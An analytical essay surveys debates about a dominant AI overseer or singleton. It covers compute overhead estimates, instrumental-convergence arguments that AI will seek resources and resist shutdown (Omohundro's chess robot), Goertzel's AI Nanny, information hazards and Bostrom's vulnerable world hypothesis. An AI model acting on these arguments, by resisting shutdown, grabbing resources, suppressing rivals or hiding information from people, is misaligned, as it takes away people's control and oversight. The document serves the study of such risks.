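Leitl did not see how the "despot" could consume much less than 90% of all resources. It would also slow the fastest possible pace of life by an unspecified amount.

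The premises do not yield that figure. If the agents use a total of *A* and the wardens use *W*, the overseer's share is

*W* / (*A* + *W*),

which reaches 90% when the wardens use nine times as much as the agents. Leitl gave no reason for nine. If all agents are equal and every warden is slightly larger than an agent, the share is just over half. If the largest agent is a thousand times the average and every warden has to exceed it, the share is above 99.9%. A complete model of the world inside each warden would need more hardware than exists. The wardens would have to use rough models, and Leitl did not estimate how rough they could be. He also conceded that the world is too nonlinear for anyone to predict it very far, so even huge models might not do the job.

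### Hard bounds and soft bounds

How much computing an overseer would consume depends mostly on the kind of limit it enforces. Leitl distinguished a hard bound, under which an agent tries to do something and fails, from a soft bound, under which the agent never comes to want it. His example of a soft bound was never feeling inclined to poke out your neighbour's eye.

To enforce a hard bound, the overseer has to recognize the forbidden act and block it. A soft bound takes far more computing, because the overseer has to simulate several possible futures of the agent's mind, find the ones in which the wish forms, and work out what small push now would steer the mind away from them. Suppose that simulating a mind takes as much computing as running it. If the overseer tests three possible pushes for every second of the agent's life and simulates the results of each for three seconds, it runs nine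 simulated seconds for each real one. The simulations then use 90% of the computing, even though they look only three seconds ahead. Leitl did not make this calculation, but it shows how easily an overseer that steers thoughts could reach or exceed his figure.

Yudkowsky replied within two hours and rejected soft bounds as "pure evil and grossly unnecessary". He envisioned an overseer that carries out permitted requests, refuses the others, and seldom has to correct anybody. He argued that an act that violates another person's wishes should be easy to detect because it requires manipulating that person's property. He considered perfect prediction convenient but unnecessary. If an act is so subtle that the overseer can't tell whether it is good or bad for the person doing it, he considered that the person's "own lookout".

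He also denied that the builders would have to specify friendliness completely at the start. They would need only an unambiguous reference to it. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a person could refer to "the truth value of Fermat's Last Theorem" without knowing what it was, and an AI could fill in the answer once it was intelligent enough. The millionfold speed makes no difference if the wardens speed up along with everyone else.

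These replies refute the 90% estimate as a claim about overseers in general. Leitl had estimated the computing needed by an overseer that forecasts consequences and steers minds, while Yudkowsky was proposing one that guards boundaries. Yudkowsky did not estimate how much computing his version would need, but he expected its mind to be the largest in the civilization "by several orders of magnitude". The share of computing this implies depends on the number of citizens. A mind a thousand times the size of any one citizen's would use less than a millionth of the total in a civilization of six billion equal citizens, but 99% in a civilization of ten.

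Yudkowsky quoted the point about light delay but did not answer it. The delay is less of a problem for his scheme than for Leitl's, because an interface can immediately block an attempt to overwrite a neighbour's memory, without waiting for information from the other side of the Solar System. Distance matters more when a plot is spread across several places and each part looks innocent on its own.

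A larger gap concerns harm that never touches anyone else's property. The "own lookout" reply covers people who hurt themselves, but not people who hurt others by deception or through a long chain of permitted acts. It also does not cover the tortured simulations that Yudkowsky had used in 2001 to argue for a Sysop. Somebody who runs a simulated prison on their own computing matter interferes with no neighbour, so the low-computation overseer of 2002 would miss the prisoners, although protecting such victims was the reason for the ban on leaving. To find them, an overseer would have to examine private programs and decide which are conscious. That would take much more computing than a check at the boundary, and nobody in the exchange estimated how much.

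### Whether losing nine tenths matters

Yudkowsky then accepted the 90% overhead for the sake of argument and asked, "So what?" He estimated that the Solar System has about 10³³ grams of matter and "ten-to-the-fifty-something" computing elements. He wrote that giving the citizens 10⁵¹ bytes instead of 10⁵² feels more like a 2% overhead than a 90% one.

Both percentages are correct, but on different scales. Falling from 10⁵² bytes to 10⁵¹ removes 90% of the bytes. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one step, the citizens go from 52 steps to 51 and keep about 98%. The disagreement is therefore about how value grows with compute. If it grows linearly, each extra byte is worth as much as the last, and the overseer destroys 90% of the value the civilization could have had. If it grows logarithmically, going from ten units to a hundred is worth as much as going from a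 hundred to a thousand, and a tenfold loss removes one step however much compute the citizens have.

The 2% depends on counting from a single byte, on which nobody can live. A more natural zero is the least compute that supports a life worth having. If a citizen's budget is *x* and this minimum is *m*, logarithmic value is log₁₀(*x*/*m*), and a tenfold cut removes

1 / log₁₀(*x*/*m*)

of it. If the minimum is one of Yudkowsky's Minimum Living Spaces, the loss is about 11% for a person with a billion of them and 7% for a person with a quadrillion, roughly the range he had guessed at in 2001. If the population grows until each citizen has only a hundred times the minimum, the same cut takes half the value of a life. At ten times the minimum it takes all of it.

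If no resources are spare, as Leitl's first premise holds, many agents probably do live near the minimum. Yudkowsky doubted the premise in 2002 because secure property would remove the need to rush for unclaimed matter. But in a September 2000 message that Samantha Atkins quoted in *Re: Transparency and IP*, he had found it "easily conceivable" that fast-running minds would use up the Solar System within hours.

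Logarithmic value is most plausible for one person's computing budget, because a mind that already has a billion times what it needs may gain little from ten times more. It is less plausible for the number of people. If every additional good life counts equally, a civilization that can support only a tenth as many lives has lost 90% of its value, however comfortable those lives are. Goetz counted lives this way and concluded that an overseer without sentience would cut the amount of sentient life by at least half. An overseer whose own computation included worthwhile experience would waste less.

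The loss can also be measured as a delay. If available resources keep doubling, citizens who get a tenth of them lag by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings. With a doubling every ten years, they reach any given level 33 years late. Yudkowsky said the overhead would matter even less while resources were expanding, and he was right for as long as they keep doubling at a steady rate. That can't continue indefinitely, because nothing travels faster than light. The resources of a civilization spreading outwards at a steady speed grow roughly with the cube of time, so reaching ten times as much takes about 2.15 times as long. The citizens would reach the level expected after 1,000 years of expansion about 1,150 years late, and the delay would grow for each higher level. Once no resources were left to claim, they would never catch up.

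All these figures are small compared with the uncertainty about the total. Earlier in the same thread, Bradbury had assumed that a cubic centimetre of computing matter could hold about 100,000 human-equivalent minds. Leitl thought that a single mind would fill a small orange or a glass of water, because the limit is the number of bits a mind must store, not its processing rate. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten million or more. The overseer's factor of ten would still matter, because it would leave the citizens with only a tenth of the total, whatever that turns out to be.

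The resources an overseer would use also have to be compared with those people would spend on defence without one. Yudkowsky objected to the word "despot" because, in the world Leitl expected, everyone would have to stay "in defense-mode every minute of the day". If independent powers spend a fraction *d* of their resources on guarding against one another, and an overseer would use a fraction *c*, citizens have more left under the overseer only when *c* is smaller than *d*. With Leitl's figure of 90% for *c*, mutual defence would have to consume more than 90% of all resources for an overseer to leave citizens with more. Neither man estimated *d*. In Dai's fourth outcome, where defence is much easier than attack, *d* could be so small that even an overseer that used few resources would use more than mutual defence.

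## 2004–2014: self-interested and benevolent reasons to ration resources

The debates of 2000–2002 mostly assumed a well-meaning overseer and focused on what it would forbid and how much hardware it would use. Over the next decade, writers offered two reasons to expect an overseer to ration other agents' resources. AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources and protect itself, which makes a strong rival a danger to it. Bostrom developed that argument and also argued that competition between free agents could destroy everything worth having, so even a kind overseer might have to restrain some of them.

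### Why a rival is a problem for almost any goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot will resist being switched off because it would then win no more games, and it will try to break into other machines because more computing power lets it play better.

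Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that an agent wants resources early, partly because whoever claims them first can keep others from using them. If others already hold them, it has reason to get them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Omohundro recommended giving AI systems cooperative goals and creating laws and enforcement for them like those that restrain human sociopaths. Such laws work only while someone is strong enough to enforce them, and nobody could enforce them against a dominant superintelligence.

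Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguished an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help it achieve them. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include survival, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats.

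Bostrom also suggests that a singleton unsure of remaining stable may avoid developing technology within its own domain that would make rebellion easier, even if that technology has good uses. It would then deny its subjects useful tools without wanting anything they own.

Applied to an overseer and a weaker mind, the argument needs five premises:

1. The overseer's goal depends on the future, and the overseer plans for it competently.
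2. More resources or more security would improve its chances of reaching the goal.
3. The weaker mind holds resources that the overseer could use, or could gain enough compute to get in its way.
4. Taking the resources, or capping the weaker mind's compute, costs less than it brings in.
5. The overseer doesn't care enough about the weaker mind to forgo the gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tested the last two premises in a mathematical model. An agent acts in a universe of separate regions, and its total utility is the sum of the values it places on their final states. Let *u* be the best it can do elsewhere without one region's resources, *U* what it can do elsewhere with them, and *Δ* the most that the region's own state can matter to it. If exploiting the region pays for itself and

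*U* − *u* > *Δ*,

every optimal plan exploits the region. An agent that is indifferent to the region has a *Δ* of zero, so any useful gain is enough.

The model also counts against the claim that a superintelligence would ignore humans because space holds so much more energy. According to the paper, each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules, equal to only about ten days of sunlight. But an agent with plenty of energy elsewhere still gains by taking the living matter as well, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. By the same reasoning, a powerful agent would trade with weaker ones only while trade gained it more than force.

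In the paper's simplest example, regions consist of bits, and the agent either burns a bit for energy or sets it to the value it prefers. When the agent cares about a region, it rearranges the region to suit its own preferences rather than leaving it alone. An overseer could therefore care what happens in a weaker mind's territory and still override every choice that mind makes. To leave the mind alone, it would have to value the mind's own choices.

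Researchers still dispute how much the argument predicts. Alex Turner and colleagues conjectured that the best policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they gave little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends the idea that power helps with most goals, but shows that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing what the agent wants.

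For example, suppose one option keeps nine outcomes within reach and another leads to a tenth. If a randomly chosen goal is equally likely to be best served by any of the ten, the first option is better for it 90% of the time. If the first option keeps all ten within reach, the second is never better. Tarsney accordingly finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so it fits an agent about to become an overseer better than it fits most others. But an agent might gain power without taking much of it from everybody else.

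### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Even an agent that wants very little can have a use for more resources. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. If it starts with a 1% doubt and each check cuts the doubt tenfold, four checks bring it down to one in a million. A fifth adds less than a millionth to its confidence, but the agent will run that check and every later one if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

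An agent that cares only about its home planet has similar reasons to expand. It could use distant matter to compute better ways of running the planet, or to build thicker defences around it. Bostrom expects that once self-copying spacecraft exist, expansion will take so few resources that even a tiny benefit would justify it.

Modest goals therefore weaken the premise that more resources help, without removing it, and make it much easier to defeat the premise that taking them has little downside for the agent. If the paperclip agent even slightly valued leaving other people's matter alone, it would stop after a few checks. The argument also fails for an agent whose goal ends tomorrow, because it has little reason to worry about a rival that will take years to grow. It fails too for an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that such an agent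 might settle for building a second, more ambitious agent to do the work.

A modest overseer may still want to keep others weak in self-defence, even if it wants nothing they have, because a rival could melt the 32 paperclips or invade the home planet. Whether it would act depends on the risks. Bostrom concedes that the reasoning becomes complicated, in ways nobody fully understands, for a superintelligence that isn't sure whether others as powerful exist. It might suspect that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, which could be watching how it behaves.

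### What competition might select for

The benevolent argument is older. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways in which a civilization could grow richer and more complex while losing everything of value. In one, uploaded minds start to buy arithmetic, language and even personal decisions from specialized modules. Uploads that do these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. The economy flourishes, but eventually nobody in it may be conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because any that take time to joke, play or fall in love are outcompeted.

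Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and pastimes such as dancing and conversation "eudaemonic", from a Greek word for flourishing. Such pastimes may have helped our ancestors survive but could be useless to a population of software. Bostrom claims that nobody has good grounds for confidence that eudaemonic agents will last, though he does not predict that they will disappear.

Digital copying would make the process fast. A variant that starts as one mind in a million and leaves 1% more copies than the others in each generation would reach half the population after about 1,390 generations. That would take almost 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but under four years for minds that copy themselves daily. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

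Eudaemonic agents might try to keep their own property and ignore the competition. Bostrom gives three reasons why this may fail. More efficient agents might take the property, by force or by influencing the law. Some eudaemonic agents, or their descendants, might change their preferences over time. And if everybody wants such agents to exist in the far future but hopes that others will provide the resources, nobody will provide them. Even if the property were secure, agents that multiply faster could still claim all the territory that nobody owns yet.

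### How a singleton would intervene

Preventing dangerous agents from ever arising looks hopeless to Bostrom, because ordinary learning and growth could produce them unexpectedly. To rule that out, a society might have to ban experiments and enhancement altogether. Bostrom prefers to change the conditions that decide which agents multiply, and considers several means. A singleton could:

- ban outsourcing, or the creation of the most dangerous kinds of agent;
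- tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds;
- limit what non-eudaemonic agents may own;
- guarantee everyone's property rights.

A ban stops certain minds from running at all, and a limit on ownership caps the hardware they can run on. The tax is gentler, since outsourcing continues wherever it brings the greatest returns, but it works only if it slows the minds that multiply fast. In the example above, a tax that reduces the variant's copies by about 1% cancels its advantage. Property rights prevent theft, and a singleton that extended them to unclaimed space would also keep the fastest settlers out of places they could have reached first.

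Bostrom points out that many joyless agents would be harmless and some very useful, as other species are to humans. The singleton needs to act only against those that reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents. It can permit novelty because it keeps the power to intervene later.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* returns to the problem of copying. According to *Superintelligence 17*, if new minds draw their resources from a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short, because selection favours whoever reproduces most. The remedy is for parents to provide for their offspring from their own resources, much as Yudkowsky's Minimum Living Space would have required. This also limits copying, without anyone having to decide whose way of life is worth preserving.

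The tax requires that decision, which weakens the benevolent argument. A hard-working superintelligence with no sense of humour may have a rich inner life that its overseer fails to recognize. An overseer that only wanted to keep a competitor small could also classify it as joyless, and the competitor would have trouble proving otherwise.

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution in this way. If one country taxes its most productive minds, its neighbours outgrow it, and the selection it suppressed at home starts again between countries. Hanson similarly wrote on the Extropians list in July 2003 that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe. But Assadi identifies two alternatives to a world government in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, either of which could in principle stop this pressure. Independent powers could coordinate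 well enough to keep common limits, or defence could be so much easier than attack that a slow-growing society can safely ignore a fast-growing one. In the second case, nobody has to restrict anybody, although the fast growers may still take most of the unclaimed resources.

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton also brings its own danger, because an oppressive one could be worldwide and permanent. In *What is a Singleton?*, he notes that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security.

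### The race for unclaimed space

*What is a Singleton?* also lists a race to colonize space among the problems that a singleton could solve, citing a model from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, settlers send small craft, or "seeds", to stars and other "oases". Each successful seed founds a colony, which uses local resources to launch more seeds. Nobody enforces claims to empty oases, so each belongs to whoever lands first. The colonies act independently and want different things. Eventually, the front of the expansion consists of descendants of those who travelled fastest, whatever the original settlers cared about.

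At the front, on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. If a colony could regularly expect two survivors, some settlers would give up the extra one to travel faster and would pull ahead. Suppose one seed in a trillion survives the journey, so a colony at the front launches a trillion. If the colony halves the risk at every point of the route, one seed in a million survives, and if it halves the risk again, one in a thousand does. To stay ahead, a colony would therefore use up to a million times as many resources to make a seed that faces half the risk.

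Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers would consume whatever supports rapid growth and move on rather than build lasting civilizations. Slower resources, possibly including most starlight, would remain unused. Wei Dai asked in March 1998 whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

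To stop the race for unclaimed territory, an overseer would have to assign it in advance or limit the resources settlers may use to reach it. Whether the overseer could forbid settlement altogether is a separate dispute. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that good settlers could stay competitive in the race without such limits. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts" only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as the Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start using their resources for happy lives.

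The Eudaimonians' goals would hardly slow them down. A self-copying probe must carry a huge store of technical knowledge anyway, and instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to it. Since the probe also carries fuel, shielding and machinery, Shulman guesses that it might lose a trillionth of its speed. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind and, at close to the speed of light, would arrive less than four days later.

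Even a small handicap would be fatal if the race went on for ever, because the faster side would eventually surround the slower one. But because the universe is expanding, neither side can reach anything more than a few billion light-years away. If the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart and the handicap is a trillionth, the Locusts must travel 10 trillion light-years to gain 10, which is a thousand times too far even if the limit is 10 billion. If the handicap is 1%, they gain that much within 1,000 light-years. To keep the gain below 10 light-years over a race of 10 billion, the handicap has to be smaller than about one part in a billion. Shulman's reply therefore works only for settlers who postpone nearly all their enjoyment, because pausing to enjoy even a little of what they pass would slow them too much.

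The Eudaimonians would also burn some resources, whenever the extra speed gained them more than they burned. They would stop earlier than the Locusts, because the last territories offer few chances to found further colonies. An equal division without waste could be half as good as a universe with only Eudaimonians. If so, an overseer that used more than half of all resources, as Leitl's would have, would leave less for good lives than sharing the universe with Locusts would.

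Hanson accepted the logic but said the strategy takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient human, and he expected error-correcting codes to prevent almost all mutation. Bostrom had already granted that such codes can make copying reliable, but they do not stop a mind from changing as it learns, so Shulman's case is strongest for probes that learn little on the way. *Space races* adds that Hanson's model has short journeys and many generations, so selection has plenty of opportunity to act. Settlers who travel in long jumps need few generations and limited resources, though competition among them might change their strategy.

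Shulman's settlers must also be able to hold what they have claimed once they stop racing. He thought the great distances between stars would help them do this. If attackers could cross those distances and win with few resources, the Eudaimonians would have to keep devoting resources to defence and might never create the happy lives they value.

### Whether a large lead makes restriction unnecessary

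An overseer with far more compute than anyone else could easily conquer them, but might have little reason to restrict them. If it had a million times the compute of a weaker superintelligence, seizing all the weaker one's hardware would increase its own compute by only 0.0001%. If its utility rose in proportion to its resources, the rule in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model implies that it would leave the hardware alone as long as it valued doing so at more than about a millionth of everything else it cares about.

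A million-to-one lead may not last, however. A million is about 2²⁰, so if the overseer doesn't grow, a rival that doubles every week catches up in about 20 weeks. A trillion-to-one lead would last only about 40. If the overseer grows equally fast, the ratio stays the same. Under a ceiling like the one Sebastian Hagen proposed, set at a thousandth of the overseer's compute, the weaker mind could grow a thousandfold before it noticed any restriction. But a thousand minds at the ceiling would together equal the overseer, so it would also need to limit their total compute or stop them from combining.

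A rival can also grow by taking resources from others. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic model in which an AI spends resources to gain power and can then take the resources of everyone less powerful. It has to take from the weak first to get the resources it needs to overpower the strong. An overseer that protected the property of weak agents would prevent this and would restrict only the aggressor.

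*Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) gives a different reason to think that the weak might survive alongside the strong. It assumes that some problems are much harder to solve than to pose. Weak agents could make themselves so complicated that a stronger one would waste resources trying to understand them, and both sides might then prefer peace. Encryption shows how little effort this can take. If breaking a code means trying every possible key, each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work, so 20 extra bits cancel a million-to-one advantage in computing power. But a code protects only information, and the stronger agent can still destroy the computer that holds it. Encryption also makes it harder for a harmless mind to show that it is not planning an attack.

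A weapon could overturn this calculation. Suppose the overseer needs *k* units of compute to defend against each unit a rival uses to attack. If all sides use all their compute, an overseer with a million-to-one lead over each rival can hold off one rival as long as *k* is below a million, and a thousand equal rivals as long as *k* is below a thousand. If nothing can stop the weapon, no lead is large enough. The overseer would probably discover the weapon first. If the chance of discovery is proportional to compute, a single rival would discover it first about one time in a million. But discovering it first helps only if a defence exists or the overseer can keep others from discovering it too.

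With a lead this large, an overseer's selfish reason to restrict others is almost entirely fear. If it thinks a rival has more than a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, the expected loss exceeds the value of all the rival's hardware. A benevolent overseer must make a similar calculation about everyone it protects. Both are mainly uncertain about how much damage a small mind can do. If one dangerous design would be enough to do serious damage, a cap on compute might have to be so low that the mind could barely think, and withholding the design might do less harm.

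## 2011–2019: withholding knowledge as protection

Between 2011 and 2019, writers on technological risk developed the argument that some knowledge is too dangerous for a society to leave unrestricted. They were thinking mainly of humans, but a dominant superintelligence could use the same argument to withhold information from other minds. Those minds would then have to decide whether to believe its claim that the information was dangerous.

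### When true information is dangerous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom leaves out false information because most of its dangers are obvious.

A "data hazard" comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An "idea hazard" can arise without them: the suggestion that fission could power a bomb may be enough for a competent physicist, and proof that somebody has built one helps the next person who tries. An "attention hazard" can come from facts that anyone could look up, because an attacker with many options gains from learning which ones worry the defenders most.

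An overseer worried only about data could withhold some recipes. An overseer worried about ideas would have to close whole fields of research, since a superintelligence can fill in the details. If it worried about drawing attention to dangerous knowledge, it could not even publish a list of what it had withheld, because attackers would learn from the list where to look.

Basic research can also be hazardous long before anyone plans to build a weapon. Bostrom calls this a "development hazard" and gives the example of physicists who entered their field for the joy of discovery and later found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He adds that a country's own military research can help its enemies build weapons, because discoveries leak. A country that is far ahead may therefore be safest if it advances only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead. A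 dominant overseer could reason in the same way and leave many weapons uninvented, including ones it could have used itself.

Some information harms whoever receives it. In 1997 a flickering scene in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital. Software minds might face inputs that corrupt them when read, much as a virus corrupts a computer. Withholding such inputs is the easiest kind of secrecy to defend, because a mind could ask in advance to have them filtered out, as people do when they install antivirus software.

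In a "knowing-too-much hazard", knowledge makes its holder a target. After Stalin's wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials blamed appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and the state later executed them after an allegedly unrelated trial. Ignorance would have protected the doctors only from Stalin's regime, and an overseer that calls a secret dangerous to know may likewise be the source of the danger.

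The definition of an information hazard also doesn't specify whose harm counts. Bostrom notes that a report telling the police where a criminal is would be an information hazard from the criminal's point of view, even if his arrest is a good thing. An overseer could also be truthful in calling a description of its own flaws hazardous.

*Information Hazards* does not recommend censorship. Bostrom thinks the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, and that publishing more may be best when the danger comes from partial information. He warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that many insiders owe their power to their access to secrets. He ends with two opposed policies, selective restraint and an unyielding commitment to free inquiry, and does not choose between them.

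### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" that would hold back dangerous technology for a limited time. This would give humanity time to work out how to bring about a good "Singularity", a transformation of the world by minds far beyond the human level. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in buildings.

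Its programmed goals would include:

- preventing technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- avoiding acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- leaving its own goals alone, and not rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- listening to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals;
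- ceding control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel argued that nobody can practically halt technology, that mass destruction keeps getting easier, and that humans are losing the ability to monitor it. He also thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. He found the idea of a Nanny odious, but he said the same of government, which he considered necessary.

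The main technical criticism was of the claim that a Nanny would be easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had answered a similar objection by pointing out that the Nanny need not keep its goals stable while redesigning itself. That removes one hard problem, but the programmers would still have to specify what counts as a threat, and the Nanny would control the world's robots. He conceded that it might misread even the instruction to stay open to the possibility that it had misread its goals. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

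He also argued that Omohundro's drives towards power apply mainly to AIs competing with rough equals. But Omohundro's chess robot had no rivals and still resisted being switched off. The Nanny's goals would also include maintaining its supremacy for 200 years, so it would have a reason to suppress challengers whether or not such drives arise by themselves.

The Nanny's expiry date is a weaker limit than it seems. Control would pass to a more intelligent AI, not back to humans. Until then, the Nanny would guard against threats to its position, most obviously a more intelligent AI, so anyone working on its successor would need its permission. If the hard problems remained unsolved after 200 years, Goertzel suggested launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If the chance of renewal were 90% each time, the Nanny would rule for 2,000 years on average. The abstract of his later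 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a version that prevents the Singularity for ever.

The rule about majority opinion is weak for a similar reason. It depends on the Nanny's prediction of what people *would* think if they knew. The Nanny could keep a secret for two centuries on the ground that an informed majority would have approved.

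### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, discovers this in 1933 and wants to keep it secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret.

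The hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- states cannot reliably detect and stop every dangerous act by individuals and small groups;
- nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests conflict;
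- people and states have widely varied motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which it could come about:

| Vulnerability | Example | Cause | Main remedy |
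|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Responsible people miss a hidden risk | More caution before the first use |
| Type-1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb | Destruction is easy and a few people want it | Near-total surveillance and rapid interception |
| Type-2a | Whoever launches nuclear weapons first wins | A few powerful actors gain from a devastating act | Effective global governance |
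| Type-2b | Global warming is several times worse | Very many actors each gain from doing slight damage | Global governance, sometimes with surveillance |

A well-informed overseer with worldwide reach could supply both the surveillance and the governance. It would help less against Type-0 vulnerabilities, because the overseer itself might run the dangerous experiment.

Bostrom considers censorship at best a stopgap against Type-1 vulnerabilities, because secrets leak and other people rediscover them. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. He finds that scientists' known attempts to censor themselves were mostly half-hearted and ineffective, though he notes that a successful attempt might leave no public record.

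Making people less destructive would not help much either. Suppose that a million people would use a black ball, and that the number of users needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude. Civilization is devastated if that number is between one and a million, a range of six orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people shortens this range by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, which removes 5% of the risk. If only a thousand people were willing, halving their number would remove 10%. These figures match the 5% or 10% that Bostrom considers plausible.

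The remaining option is to watch everybody, as in Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", where each person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI programs examine the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might misuse such a system. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

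He expects that such policing, together with effective global governance, would make it safe to keep inventing things even if the hypothesis is true. Surveillance can therefore partly replace secrecy, because an overseer that can stop every attempt to build a weapon has less need to hide how the weapon works. An overseer that watches everyone and also withholds knowledge needs a separate reason, for example that a superintelligence could finish the design internally and use it before anyone could intervene.

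### What Bostrom claims and what he recommends

Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. He mainly argues that if there are black balls of the kinds he describes, a *general* ability to survive them requires much stronger policing and global governance. This gives a reason to build both, roughly in proportion to how likely it is that the world is vulnerable, but other reasons may outweigh it. He lists some dangers of building them, including a world government that never allows anyone to try an alternative, and declines to judge whether building them would be better overall.

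His near-term suggestions are much more modest. They include background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA for customers, so that fewer people own the machines. An overseer could similarly give a weaker mind the benefits of dangerous knowledge without sharing the knowledge, though the weaker mind would depend on the overseer for every use.

The argument also covers only acts that a very large majority strongly rejects. It gives an overseer no reason to hide its political record, but it does support preparing early. A blogger might turn last week's biology paper into a recipe for mass murder, leaving only hours or days to respond, which is too little time to build a worldwide surveillance system. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries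 a risk even if nobody intends to impose totalitarian rule.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that this policy means waiting for black balls to appear. He would rather map the space of possible technologies, find the dangerous ones and leave them undeveloped. But a good map of undiscovered weapons would be an extreme attention hazard, so whoever held it would have to keep it secret.

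His other objection is that oppressive control creates some of the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. The novel is not evidence of how common this is. Surveillance that stops 99% of attackers still reduces the number of attacks unless it also multiplies the number of attackers by at least a hundred. But even a much smaller increase could matter with a technology that attackers need to use successfully only once.

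### Why the excluded cannot audit a secret

Suppose that an overseer refuses to show a weaker superintelligence a document because it describes an unstoppable weapon. To check that claim, the weaker superintelligence would have to read the document or learn enough to work out the rest. So if the overseer is right to withhold the document, it is also right not to explain the refusal. Szilard had the same problem as the keeper of a secret, since he could not prove his good faith without revealing it.

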